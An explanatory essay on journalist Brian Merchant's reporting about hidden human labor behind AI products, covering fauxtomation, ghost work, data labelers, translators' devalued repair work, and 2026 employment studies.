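# Brian Merchant on the hidden human labor behind AI systems

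## Who Brian Merchant is and which ideas he draws on

Brian Merchant is an American technology journalist who writes about automation and artificial intelligence from the perspective of the people whose work they change. One of his recurring subjects is hidden human labor. People label the examples AI models learn from, screen out violent posts, guide machines remotely and fix their mistakes, while customers see a product that seems to run by itself. The main terms for this are "fauxtomation", coined by the writer and filmmaker Astra Taylor, and "ghost work", coined by the researchers Mary L. Gray and Siddharth Suri. The two terms mean different things, and Merchant's usage matches neither exactly.

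Merchant was a senior editor at Motherboard, Vice's technology site, where he also co-founded Terraform, an outlet for speculative fiction. His first book, *The One Device* (2017), is a history of the iPhone. At Gizmodo, another technology site, he founded Automaton, a project on AI and the future of work. His second book, *Blood in the Machine* (2023), is about the Luddites, the English clothworkers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. He became the technology columnist of the Los Angeles Times in January 2023, and the paper laid him off a year later along with more than a fifth of its newsroom. He then joined the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the large AI companies, as journalist in residence. Talking Biz News described his project there as a close look at those companies' business models, and the institute still listed him under that title in October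 2026. Since February 2025 he has worked full time on a newsletter also called *Blood in the Machine*. The newsletter had more than 45,000 subscribers in October 2026, and its series "AI Killed My Job" collects workers' own accounts.

Merchant planned to cover hidden work from the start of Automaton. In Gizmodo's *Introducing Automaton*, he promised to listen for the human voices in the datasets that train algorithms, and to try out the apps that "obscure age-old underpaid human labor." He ended with "It's just a man in here," a joke on the project's name. The standard historical comparison is the Mechanical Turk, a robed figure that the inventor Wolfgang von Kempelen first showed in the early 1770s and claimed was a machine that could play full games of chess. Scientific American's *A Brief History of Automatons That Were Actually People* explains that a human player sat in a chamber beneath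 the board and controlled the figure by candlelight, and that the clockwork von Kempelen displayed to audiences was just for show.

### Fauxtomation

In *The Automation Charade*, an essay for the magazine Logic, Taylor (2018) proposed the word fauxtomation for apparent automation that hides the human work it depends on. Her main example is a touchscreen kiosk at McDonald's. In Forbes, Ed Rensi, a former chief executive of the chain, had blamed the "job-replacing" kiosks on the campaign for a $15 minimum wage and pointed to a company video of them. Taylor saw very little automation in the video. Customers entered the orders that a cashier used to enter, and did it for free, while employees hovered nearby and carried meals to the tables.

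The work a customer does at a kiosk is hidden in the sense that people don't recognize tapping a screen as work. Taylor takes this point from socialist feminism, which has long studied unpaid labor that few people count. She cites Ruth Cowan's history of household technology, in which electric irons and vacuum cleaners raised the expected standard of cleanliness and so added to the chores of the women who used them.

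Content moderation, the job of reviewing posts, images or model outputs and removing what breaks the rules, hides the worker more literally. Taylor wrote that hundreds of thousands of people, many of them in lower-wage countries such as the Philippines and India, kept beheadings and animal torture out of users' feeds. Users tend to suppose that algorithms do this work. She objects that the public fails to value these people and also wrongly concludes that machines are "smarter than they really are."

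Taylor uses her term loosely. She also applies it to a Wi-Fi oven that scans barcodes for reheating instructions, which involves no hidden worker. Her objection there is that the oven is an expensive toaster with a grand slogan. Some later writers have focused more closely on hidden workers. Scientific American gives the example of a food delivery robot that a person steers remotely, and Pioneer Works' *The New Mechanical Turks* gives the example of a shopping site's chat window, where an underpaid contractor may be typing. These examples show that the pattern exists, but not how much of what companies sell as automated fits it.

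### Ghost work

Gray, an anthropologist, and Suri, a computer scientist, approached the subject by studying the jobs. Their book *Ghost Work* (Gray and Suri, 2019) takes its title from their name for the unseen, on-demand human tasks that keep websites, apps and AI running. A company breaks a project into small pieces, and its software posts each piece to a labor platform through an API, the set of commands by which one program calls on another. Someone who is logged in claims the task, often within seconds, and completes it. If the answer passes a check, the platform pays for that one task. Amazon runs the best-known marketplace of this kind, Mechanical Turk, named after the chess machine. For the programmer, sending a question to a person looks much like sending an instruction to a processor, which partly explains why the person goes unnoticed.

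Joan, one of the workers in the book, lives in Houston and judges pictures that social media users have flagged as offensive. With years of practice, she makes about $40 in an average ten-hour day. Another worker, Justin, is a stay-at-home father who did data labeling, which means tagging, rating or writing examples that an AI model learns from. His task involved pictures of furniture, and he had to spend a long time on Google looking up what a camelback couch was before he could answer.

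The most striking case concerns Uber, which asked drivers for a selfie to confirm their identity. If a driver had shaved off his beard and the new picture no longer matched the one on file, Uber's software would suspend his account and send both pictures to a platform called CrowdFlower. A worker there, perhaps in Hyderabad, had a limited time to decide whether they showed the same man. Gray and Suri estimate that one in every 100 Uber pickups in the United States involved such a check, or roughly 13,000 a day. They invented the characters in this scene and say they never watched this particular task, but reconstructed it from time spent with people who do similar work.

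They judge such work less harshly than Taylor does. They call on-demand employment "neither inherently good nor bad" and think it becomes ghost work when the law leaves it undefined and customers cannot see it. For instance, a worker whose answer fails the check goes unpaid and has no meaningful way to complain.

Parts of the book are out of date. Gray and Suri argued that moderators were needed partly because software could not tell hate speech from sarcasm, and AI systems have become far better at such distinctions since 2019. But the labor market they described still exists. In *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed Posada, a Yale scholar whose new book follows Venezuelans who became important data workers for the AI industry during their country's economic collapse. Posada says gig-style terms are now spreading even to doctors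 and lawyers.

Fauxtomation is a false appearance of automation and ghost work is a kind of job, so either can occur without the other. Someone who labels street photographs for a few cents apiece is doing ghost work even if the company that buys the labels never claims its product is fully automatic. A shopper at a self-checkout is not doing ghost work, since no platform sends her tasks and nobody pays her. But if the store presents the kiosk as automation when she has in effect become the cashier, that is fauxtomation. The Uber check was both, because a stranger made a decision that the driver and passenger would have attributed to software.

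The two claims also need different evidence. A reporter who wants to show that a job is ghost work has to find out how tasks reach the worker, what they pay and who can see the person doing them. Showing fauxtomation requires comparing what customers believe about a product with who carries out the task. Terrible conditions in a labeling office are serious in themselves, but they are not evidence that the finished product needs people to run it.

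People use these terms less neatly than this. In an essay on labor in AI development, the Social Science Research Council notes that people use "ghost work" mainly for data annotation (also called data labeling). The essay discusses people who pose as AI separately. It also describes Amazon delivery drivers whose daily rounds supply data for 3D maps, a second, unpaid job that isn't in their job descriptions. Neither term fits those drivers very well.

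### When people do the work

The human work behind an AI system can be sorted by when it takes place. Training-time labor comes before anyone uses the system, as when a person labels photograph after photograph "dog" or "cat" so that a phone can later recognize the family pet. Run-time labor happens while the system is serving a customer, as when a worker compared the Uber driver's two pictures while the passenger waited at the curb. Repair labor corrects the output afterward, as when a translator rewrites the sentences a machine translation got wrong. Merchant does not sort the work this way. Gray and Suri come closest, since they separate the people who help a system learn from the people who step in when it falls short. The categories can overlap, since a moderator who takes down a post is doing run-time labor, and a company can use the same decision to train its next model. Still, the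 timing matters a good deal for any claim about autonomy, meaning the degree to which a system completes a task without human help during the task.

### What Merchant takes from each

Merchant draws most clearly on Taylor. His 2019 Gizmodo article on self-checkout is built around his own category, "shitty automation," which covers phone menus, checkout kiosks and other systems that companies usually install to save on labor and that make daily life worse. In it he credits Taylor with the word "fauxtomation," but he explains it as companies using the logic of automation to cut wages, hours, benefits or whole jobs, whether or not the replacement is up to the task.

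Merchant's gloss shifts the meaning of Taylor's word from who is really doing the work to what an employer gains by installing the machine. Read literally, his gloss, unlike her definition, would cover a robot that did the entire job well, as long as the employer used it to reduce staff. Both ideas are in Taylor's essay, which also describes employers threatening workers with machines, and Merchant seems to have emphasized the one that interested him most.

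Still, the reporting in the Gizmodo article also supports Taylor's sense of the word. Merchant traces the transfer of work to shoppers back to 1916, when Clarence Saunders opened Piggly Wiggly, the first self-service supermarket, where customers fetched goods that clerks used to fetch for them. Alexandra Mateescu, an ethnographer at the research institute Data & Society, told him that one attendant may watch as many as six checkout machines, helping confused shoppers and looking out for theft. When lines grew long, managers raised the quota of shoppers to send through the machines without adding staff. Mateescu calls the result invisible labor, work that the system depends on but management does not recognize.

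Mateescu and her co-author, Madeleine Clare Elish, did the fieldwork behind these remarks. Merchant contributed the interview, the history and the argument. He also repeats a manufacturer's sales claim, which he found in the work of the sociologist Christopher Andrews, that four kiosks with one attendant need about 150 fewer labor hours a week than regular checkouts. That figure covers only the store's labor, not the time shoppers spend scanning.

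The article is weaker on whether self-checkout works. Merchant says he has never got through a grocery self-checkout without calling an employee over, but that is one person's experience. Smith (2023), a fan of the machines, quotes that line in a defense of them. Mateescu herself told Merchant that the kiosks do "work" for retailers, up to a point, if they cut costs.

Seven years later, in September 2026, Taylor and the writer Naomi Klein were guests on Merchant's show. They mainly discussed *End Times Fascism*, the book they had just written together, but Merchant (2026), in *AI may "kill all humans," industry leaders say*, lists "The Automation Charade" among the articles mentioned in the episode. The word "fauxtomation" seems to be rare in Merchant's writing, and he generally prefers plainer language. For example, *The real AI jobs apocalypse* (Merchant, 2026), an episode from earlier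 the same month, lists the human labor behind Waymo's driverless cars as one of its topics.

Merchant's connection to Gray and Suri is looser still. He writes about many of the jobs they describe, but he does not appear to use the term "ghost work" or cite their book, so it is safer to say that they share a subject than that he borrowed from them.

Working Library's *Fauxtomation* sets Taylor's idea beside passages from Merchant's second book, including one on the cotton gin. Merchant writes there that the gin worked so well it greatly increased the demand for people to hoe and pick cotton, and so gave American slavery a new economic purpose. The pairing is Working Library's rather than Merchant's, and it is not an exact fit, because the gin did what its makers said it would and nobody thought the picking was automated. The passage is about what a successful machine did to the work that remained,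 which is closer to Cowan's vacuum cleaners than to the man under the chessboard.

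## The workers in his reporting

Merchant has reported most on the work left for people after automation. Since 2025 he has collected accounts from translators, copywriters, artists and tech workers, some of whom now correct AI output for less than they used to earn doing the work themselves. He has done much less first-hand reporting on the other workers behind AI. He seems to have published few interviews of his own with data labelers or content moderators, and he mostly discusses other people's findings on remote operation, such as the staff who help Waymo's cars. His best original evidence is therefore about repairing AI output rather than training and running AI systems, which is the labor most people picture behind them.

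### "AI Killed My Job"

Merchant began *AI Killed My Job* in 2025 with an open invitation to people whose work AI had affected. Early on, he told Charter, a workplace publication, that he had received hundreds of responses. He groups them by trade. Tech workers came first, followed by translators on August 21, 2025, artists that September and copywriters in December.

The tech installment includes people who lost their jobs at CrowdStrike and Dropbox, in layoffs that Merchant ties to "AI-first" strategies. A Google worker described colleagues feeding AI-generated code into key infrastructure with few safeguards. Charter printed Merchant's summary of this with a response from Google, which said that its engineers had rigorous standards for reviewing code and that AI was generating roughly 30% of the company's code at the time. One employee's testimony isn't enough to establish which of these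 conflicting accounts is closer to the truth. Merchant says most of the people who wrote to him at that stage still had jobs and complained that managers were using AI to speed up their work.

Translation is the clearest example of repair labor. Merchant introduced his installment on translators by saying that rates were plummeting, work was drying up, and translators were thinking of leaving the field. *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), a podcast episode from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, discusses how pay falls through what Merchant calls "classic de-skilling." Software translates the text first, and the translator checks the result. Management then reasons that checking takes less skill than translating, so it cuts the rate or gives the job to someone cheaper.

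Testimony about falling rates doesn't show how much income a translator has lost unless it also includes how long each job takes. As an invented example, suppose she used to charge 12 cents a word and translated 400 words an hour, earning $48. If checking pays 6 cents a word, she has to get through 800 words an hour to earn the same. She might manage that with a clean draft, but if she has to go back to the original and rewrite every other sentence, she might get through only 500 words and earn $30.

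The copywriters give similar accounts. Willison (2025), in *Copywriters reveal how AI has decimated their industry*, counts 12 of them in the December installment and quotes one who had looked forward to a full career and to employing other people. That copywriter felt "relegated" to editing what AI wrote and was still working through "issues of self-worth."

In a Hacker News thread reproduced by frontpage, readers argued about whether editing should pay less if the draft is no good without it. One thought that turning slop into polished copy had become the most important part of the job and deserved full human rates. Another answered that an editor who works ten times as fast leaves nine nearly as competent people looking for work, and they will offer to do it for less. The same commenter compared typesetting, which took years to master and could support a family until Photoshop and similar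 programs turned it, within a generation, into a job paying just above minimum wage. The second argument explains more, because the correction's value to the client only sets a ceiling on the fee, and competition among the people who can do it determines how far below that ceiling the fee falls.

Merchant told Charter that firms still need people to edit AI output or "duct tape it" to their existing systems, and that bosses use this as a chance to call the work "unskilled" and pay less for it. He cited Klarna, a payments company, as one that had replaced salaried staff with cheaper contract labor. Klarna had announced that AI would replace 700 call-center workers. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was starting a pilot to hire people for customer support, because too much attention to cost had lowered quality. Merchant was commenting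 on a public case, not presenting his own reporting, and the case supports only part of his point. Klarna did turn out to need people, but Siemiatkowski did not say that they would be fixing the chatbot's answers, and the company was still using the chatbot that August.

Illustrators often suffer a different loss. Many of them pay the rent with work that the public never sees, such as pictures for a company's presentations or internal magazine. Merchant told Bateman that clients now accept AI images for this work even if they are only 60% or 70% as good. Nobody corrects the images, so the illustrators lose the commissions and no repair work replaces them. Merchant had found the same thing a couple of years earlier, when he reported for Wired that some of the more aggressive video game companies had decided they could do without half of their concept artists. "AI Killed My Job" covers both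 kinds of loss, but only the translators and copywriters who stay on as editors are examples of human work inside a product that looks automated.

Even the translators' work is less hidden than the identity check in Gray and Suri's Uber scene. The agency that sends a translator a machine draft knows she exists and has to pay her. But readers don't see her skill, because when she corrects the draft well, they can't tell which sentences the software got wrong.

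### What the testimonies can show

The main objection to the series comes from Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog about AI. His post on the copywriters started the Hacker News thread, where he commented that Merchant had asked for stories from people who had lost their jobs to AI, "and so that's what he got." Willison wanted some indication of whether this had happened to a small number of copywriters or to the whole industry. When another reader called the open invitation a terrible way to look for a story, though, Willison replied that collecting personal accounts, and checking that the people are credible, is a long journalistic tradition, and that Merchant had done it very well.

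Willison is right about this. Merchant's invitation could have brought in the same 12 desperate copywriters whether AI had hurt one in a hundred copywriters or half of them. In the thread on frontpage, a full-time copywriter for software companies reported that clients try to write with AI, fail to get the result into shape, and then hire a professional for projects as big as before at 2025 rates. The invitation would probably have missed this copywriter, who has little reason to write to a series called "AI Killed My Job."

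Another commenter pointed out that people often don't know why they failed to get work, a problem that a random sample would not solve either. A freelancer whose clients stop calling may blame AI for what was really a budget cut, or assume that a client who switched to a chatbot had run out of money. Merchant knows that employers' explanations are unreliable too. He mentioned to Bateman that even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that many companies engage in "AI washing," blaming AI for layoffs they wanted to make anyway.

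Merchant does not appear to have answered Willison directly. He came closest in the July 2026 conversation with Bateman and his own podcast audience, where he called the series "a little bit self selecting" before anyone had challenged him on it.

He added that he had talked to the people AI had affected most negatively, that there were a lot of them, and that "studies do seem to reflect that," though he did not name the studies. (The published transcript is AI-generated and spells his name "Merchand" at one point, so his exact words are slightly uncertain.) The concession is fair, but the large number of workers is weaker evidence than he implies, because any additional people who answer the same invitation are self-selected too.

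Merchant told Charter that he had expected to see managers using AI to get more work out of people more often than to replace them, and that the responses bore this out. This finding holds up better than the objection might suggest, though some suspicion is warranted because he found what he expected. A series with that title should mostly attract people who have lost their jobs, which would bias the sample against this finding, yet he heard from many who had kept their jobs and found them worse.

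Outside figures on translation mostly support his reporting, although their sources have interests of their own. Lokalise, a company that sells translation software, reported that human translation fell by about 30% in 2024, according to Kent State University's *Is AI Replacing Translators?* Kent State also cites a 2025 industry survey in which half of language companies reported lower revenue. The university, which is advertising a translation degree, concludes that AI is not replacing translators and has mainly taken over low-risk texts such as menus and internal messages.

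An older report, Michigan Public's *If AI is so good, why are there still so many jobs* (2024), is more cheerful. It took up the question after Duolingo, the language-learning app, became a prominent example of a company replacing translators with AI. Its headline and Merchant's testimonies can both be accurate, because a count of jobs reveals little about how the jobs have changed. One Hacker News commenter pointed out that the main US employment survey samples about 60,000 households a month and counts anyone who worked even one hour as employed. A translator who goes from translating forty hours a week to checking machine drafts for ten would still count as an employed translator. Measuring repair labor would require data on rates, hours and tasks, and little such data exists for freelancers.

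### Data labelers in the United States and Kenya

The better evidence on data labelers comes from people other than Merchant. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report from the Communications Workers of America, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and long interviews with 15. The Alphabet Workers Union, which belongs to the Communications Workers, conducted the research with the advocacy group TechEquity. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 over a full year. A quarter relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid, and 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. Only 23% had health insurance through their employer.

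The hourly wage overstates what many of them make. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight, but only 30% said they were paid for that time. Someone with the median wage and hours who also waits eight unpaid hours a week earns $435 for 37 hours, or a little under $12 an hour.

Some of the answers also bear on the quality of the AI systems. Most workers (87%) said they regularly got tasks they had not been adequately trained for, and more than half of those who worked to an estimated time per task said the estimate was often too short to do the task accurately. About half (52%) believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% thought they were training it to replace their own.

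This survey shares a weakness with Merchant's series. No register of American data workers exists from which to draw a random sample, and a union that wants to organize these workers has a stake in the results. Still, respondents all answer the same questions and can give answers that don't fit a story of harm, and the results can be reported as percentages. The Communications Workers of America report also finds that workers value flexible and accessible work. That is easy to miss in a collection of grievances, but it matters when deciding how to improve the jobs, because a reform that raised pay but imposed fixed shifts might exclude some of the people it was meant to help.

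Conditions in Kenya can be far harsher. In *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, for the technology site 404 Media, Koebler (2026) describes Michael Geoffrey Asia, who spent eight hours a day annotating pornography frame by frame for a data labeling company. He then went to a second job as the person behind AI sex bots, exchanging messages with lonely people he suspected were in the United States, while an algorithm assigned his personas. After months of this he had insomnia, post-traumatic stress and trouble having sex with his wife. The first job was training-time labor and the second was run-time labor. If the customers believed they were talking to a machine, the second job was also fauxtomation in Taylor's literal sense.

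Asia is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better pay, benefits and mental health care for a workforce that often earns "just a few dollars a day." In February 2026 the association held one of its largest events, at the Nairobi Arboretum, to sign up members and help them tell their stories. Koebler was in Kenya for only a few days, to speak at a conference, and he relied on interviews and observation rather than a survey. But he didn't have to advertise for data labelers, because nearly everyone he spoke to had done labeling or moderation or knew someone who had, including the Uber driver who took him to one of his interviews.

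Labelers often can't say which product they are helping to build. The work usually reaches them through a platform, a subcontractor or both, so they see little more than a screen of tasks, Koebler explains in a note reprinted in Digital Humanities Now's *What It’s Like to Be a Data Labeler Training AI*. Many also work under strict non-disclosure agreements, which Asia's association wants to end.

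## Why he thinks companies hide the work

Non-disclosure agreements help explain how data labelers stay out of sight, but not why companies want them hidden. Merchant does not seem to have answered that question in any one place, though his articles since 2019 contain the parts of an answer. He argues that managers choose to replace or downgrade workers, that talk of automation obscures this choice and devalues the work that remains, and that a machine that looks powerful is easier to sell. He writes much more about managers and marketing than about the hidden workers, so readers have to make some of the connections themselves.

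### Managers, wages and marketing

The argument about managers comes from another 2019 Gizmodo article, *'Robots' Are Not 'Coming for Your Job'—Management Is*. Merchant objected to headlines such as CNN's "Smart robots could soon steal your job." He wrote that such a headline usually means a chief executive wants to cut the operating budget by 15% and has just heard a pitch for software that is supposed to do the work of thirty people in accounts payable. Headlines that describe robots as simply arriving make it seem that nobody is to blame and that workers can only brace themselves.

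He concedes that the technology sometimes does "obviously superior work" and that managers who answer to shareholders may feel they have no choice. The second concession does more damage to his argument, because if a company that kept its thirty clerks would lose its customers to a competitor that didn't, the manager's choice explains little about why the clerks lost their jobs. Merchant answers that the manager is still making a decision, and that seeing it as one lets people ask whether a particular system is worth installing. This answer works well for bad phone menus, but less well where the software is plainly cheaper and better.

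Merchant also directs most of the article's blame at journalists and think tanks. He lists one of Gizmodo's own headlines and admits he has used the phrase himself. He thinks businesses and business-friendly institutes shaped the conversation, but reporters repeating a phrase because it attracts clicks is weak evidence that any company set out to hide something.

His argument about wages is more scattered. Notre Dame's *There's an Automation Crisis Underway Right Now, It's Just Mostly Invisible* summarizes a Gizmodo article in which he discussed a study of automation's effects on individual workers. The study found long-term wage losses but no mass layoffs, and Merchant argued that such slow harm is harder to organize against because it is less visible. His later remark to Charter, that bosses call the editing of AI output "unskilled" and pay less for it, suggests how such losses might happen.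 If clients credit the software with a translation, the person who corrected it has a weak claim to a translator's full fee. Merchant comes close to saying that companies hide people in order to pay them less.

He is most explicit about marketing. In *Afraid of AI?* (Los Angeles Times, 2023), he asked why Sam Altman would keep telling the public that he was "a little bit scared" of a product he was selling. He answered that fear sells it, because curious people try the service and large companies, which he expected to provide most of OpenAI's income, conclude that they can't survive without it. He cited the historian David Noble, who attributed much of the factory automation of the 1970s and 1980s to managers' fear of missing out. Merchant wrote that managers who expect their competitors to adopt a labor-saving machine will buy it too, "regardless of the ultimate utility."

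This explains why a frightening reputation is useful to OpenAI. But a warning can be both profitable and true, so the argument doesn't show that Altman was insincere or that the danger was imaginary. It also fits one of Merchant's own examples badly. Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and hundreds of AI researchers had signed an open letter that week asking for a pause in AI development, which people trying to sell more AI would be unlikely to request.

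Hidden workers play almost no part in the column's argument, though Merchant does write that worry about an all-powerful AI obscures nearer problems, including the falling value of copywriters' and artists' work. The linguist Emily Bender connects fear with labor more directly. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her telling the BBC that the companies' warnings draw attention away from environmental destruction and "labour exploitation." Neither point gives companies a motive for hiding workers without the further assumption that customers would pay less for an impressive machine if they knew how many people were helping it. That assumption is plausible, but the column offers no example.

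In *Why office workers are turning against AI* (September 2026), Merchant discusses an analysis by Glassdoor, a site where employees review their employers. Directors and more senior managers wrote about AI most favorably, while 98% of insurance claims adjusters' comments on it were negative. Across all reviews that mentioned AI, the positive share fell from 81% in 2019 to 43% in 2026. He concludes that people's feelings about AI at work depend on how much power they have there. The figures fit his view that managers buy AI and other people have to use it. He also says executives' talk of a jobs apocalypse has "undoubtedly underwritten much of the investment" in AI. The reviews can't support that claim, because they show who likes the software and not why a company bought it.

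### The Luddites and the cotton gin

Merchant's historical support comes mainly from his second book, in which the Luddites opposed the way factory owners used machines but did not fear machines in general. In *We should all be Luddites now*, Karpf takes from the book that they were skilled artisans with a record of adopting new tools, and that their rebellion was about labor power. To show the alternative the owners offered, Merchant describes Robert Blincoe, who went to work in a cotton mill at seven and lost the end of a finger in the gears of a spinning frame. Merchant writes that a doctor dressed the wound and sent him back to work.

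The comparison with the Luddites supports the claim that a machine's effect on workers depends on who controls it, since the artisans could have used the same frame in a workshop they ran themselves. It does much less to explain why companies hide the work. The Luddites could smash the machines because they knew who owned them and where they were, and no mill owner pretended that the spinning frames ran without children. A data labeler in Nairobi who doesn't know which company will use her work is in nearly the opposite position.

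The success of the cotton gin, which separates the fiber from the seed, increased the amount of miserable work because cheaper processing made it profitable to grow more cotton. According to Baptist (2019), in *Toward a Political Economy of Slave Labor*, enslaved African Americans did everything by hand, from clearing the forest to delivering a bale of some 400 pounds to the steamboat landing. Data labeling is similar to some extent, since the success of AI models created much of the demand for it.

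Coercion weakens the comparison. Employers who need more free workers usually have to offer better pay, but enslaved people could neither quit nor bargain, so growing demand only strengthened slavery. The gin is also an awkward precedent for someone who argues that automation eliminates people's jobs, because it raised the demand for labor. Baptist's complaint about how Americans tell the story is closer to Merchant's subject than the machine is. Every high school student hears about Eli Whitney's gin, he writes, and "there the story is dropped," before it reaches the people who did the rest of the work.

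### How AI can cost jobs and still need people

Merchant says that people are losing their jobs to AI and also that it is less automatic than its sellers claim. He reconciles these claims by distinguishing what a product can do from what an employer can do with it, so even a product that needs constant human help can lead to job losses. He wrote in the Los Angeles Times that companies will find the sales pitch alluring whether or not the product works, and that copywriters, coders and artists will find their work "not necessarily replaced but devalued."

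An invented example shows that this is possible. A company pays ten people $60,000 each to answer customers' letters, or $600,000 a year. It buys software for $100,000 that writes passable answers to most letters and keeps four people at $45,000 each to fix the rest, for a new total of $280,000. The software can't do the job alone, yet six people are out of work and the other four earn less. The company comes out ahead unless the worse answers cost it more than $320,000 a year in lost business.

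The two claims are compatible only while customers tolerate the lower quality or don't notice it. Otherwise, the company should eventually start hiring again, as Klarna did. Merchant's explanation of how both claims can be true also doesn't depend on the software being bad. If a very capable product let the company keep one person instead of four, his account of the manager's decision would be the same. This makes his explanation hard to refute with employment figures, because employment could fall whether the product is overrated or excellent.

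### The employment evidence of 2026

The largest recent estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps Americans adapt to AI. In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) found that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say employers are never hiring these workers, rather than laying them off.

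The 1.5 million figure is the gap between actual employment and an extended trend line, so it includes the effects of everything that has happened to office work since 2019. The researchers name higher interest rates and the unwinding of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. A reader who accepts Merchant's view of AI marketing might also notice that RAISE US's main partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). Those partnerships are a reason to look closely at the estimate, though a group trying to exaggerate AI's power would be unlikely to volunteer other explanations.

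*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study, tests the link to AI more directly by comparing occupations. It uses records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, and ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could affect. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. That left employment in the exposed group about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 jobs instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew.

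(The ranking comes from research by OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania that Merchant treated in "Afraid of AI?" as part of the marketing. He quoted a critic, Dan Greene, who said of it, "You use the new tool to tell its own fortune." The Stanford pattern also appears with other measures of exposure, so the ranking seems to have captured something real.)

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured what AI caused. The gap for young workers persists when they leave out technology companies or account for interest rates, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Both findings make AI a more likely cause. But some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. Between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, the gap falls from 18 percentage points to 9 once the researchers account for how many people in each occupation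 went to college. After they also adjust for interest rates and remote work, it is 8 points and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. College-educated occupations may be struggling for some other reason, or AI may be particularly good at what colleges teach, and the data aren't enough to tell which.

AI's role appears smaller in national surveys so far. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. In *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) of the Dallas Fed found a link between AI exposure and falling employment, but only among younger workers. They found at most a slight effect on overall unemployment.

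The Stanford results partly support Merchant's account. The employment gap for young workers comes from reduced hiring, and departures from exposed jobs did not rise. This fits his view that AI can cost jobs without mass layoffs, though his call for testimony would have missed many of the people affected, because someone who never got a first job could not report losing it to AI. The results give less support to his claim about devalued work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, report that the adjustment has appeared mainly in employment and not in base pay. But their sample includes only full-time employees, so it excludes people such as a freelance translator whose rate has halved.

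*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), written for the investment firm Apollo Global Management, found almost the reverse. Edlich and Slok estimate a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 in occupations that use AI heavily, with no detectable effect on employment. The decline was largest among low earners. They suggest that firms are taking the gains from AI through lower pay rather than smaller staffs, which is very close to what Merchant has argued since 2019. The two studies define exposure differently and cover different workers, so it would be premature to choose between them.

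None of these figures can show who does the work after a job disappears. If a company stops hiring junior support staff and sends their tasks to a contractor overseas while advertising an AI assistant, its payroll records will look much the same as if software had taken over all those tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that their pattern broadly holds when they consider outsourcing, but payroll records still don't identify the people behind a product.

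### Other reasons to keep workers out of sight

Companies could hide human work for reasons that have little to do with Merchant's argument, such as trade secrecy. Labeling instructions can reveal to competitors what a company is building and where its current model fails. A company worried about this has reason to guard its instructions and the names of its clients, but much less reason to conceal that people are involved at all, or what they earn. If it hides those facts even from customers who have signed confidentiality agreements, it probably has another motive.

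Labelers may also be invisible simply because they work for contractors. Walley (2020) describes what the labor scholar David Weil calls the "fissured workplace," in which more and more people work for subcontractors, part time or on demand, with less leverage and fewer protections. Few bank customers know who cleans their branch, even though the bank isn't trying to hide the cleaners. To test this explanation, a researcher could compare how one company treats the contractors behind its AI products with how it treats its other contractors. If both groups sign the same agreements and the company's advertising mentions neither, outsourcing is enough to explain why labelers are invisible. If Merchant is right, the company should do more to conceal contractors where automation is the selling point.

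Or the company may regard the workers as temporary. It launches a product before the software can handle every case, hires people to cover the gaps, and expects to need fewer of them each year. One way to test this explanation would be to compare the minutes of human work per completed task over several years with what the company told its investors to expect. If the minutes hardly change while the company keeps promising full automation, the explanation looks weak. A steady fall would support it but wouldn't rule out Merchant's, because a company can hide even temporary workers to help sales.

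The most direct evidence for his explanation would be internal messages in which sales staff discuss what customers may know about the people doing the work. An experiment could also offer buyers the same service with and without a description of its human reviewers and compare what they would pay. The effect might vary by product. A hospital could pay more for a system if it knew that a person checked the results, and a seller interested only in sales would then advertise the reviewers. A separate test of the wage motive would check whether a company pays less for equally difficult work once it describes the work as checking a machine.

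## Whether hidden human work shows that AI is not autonomous

Whatever a company's reasons for keeping workers out of sight, a customer who finds out about them will probably think less of the machine. Merchant does not appear to set out the reasoning behind this reaction in any one place. Written out in full, it has four steps, and he commits himself to some of them more than others:

- The product depends on people. Merchant asserts this about AI writing and translation, where he says firms still need someone to fix the output.
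- The public does not see those people. He mostly takes this for granted.
- The product therefore shows less machine ability than it seems to. Taylor states this outright. Merchant often says that AI products fall short of their marketing, but he usually argues from poor output and worse jobs, and seldom from the discovery of hidden staff.
- Forecasts built on that apparent ability therefore deserve a discount. His work only implies this. He does doubt the forecasts, and the Carnegie Endowment's summary of the episode by Bateman and Merchant explains that he sees a centuries-old power struggle where others see a technological revolution. But that is a view about employers, and it would hold even if the machines needed no help at all.

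Others more directly treat hidden human work as evidence about how autonomous a machine is. The *Remote Back Seat Operators* report (2026), from the office of Senator Edward Markey, treats the little-known staff who help driverless cars as a reason to question "the true level of autonomy" that the companies have reached. Vertesi's *Don't Be Fooled* (2024) goes further, telling readers that their automated cashier is "just someone in India."

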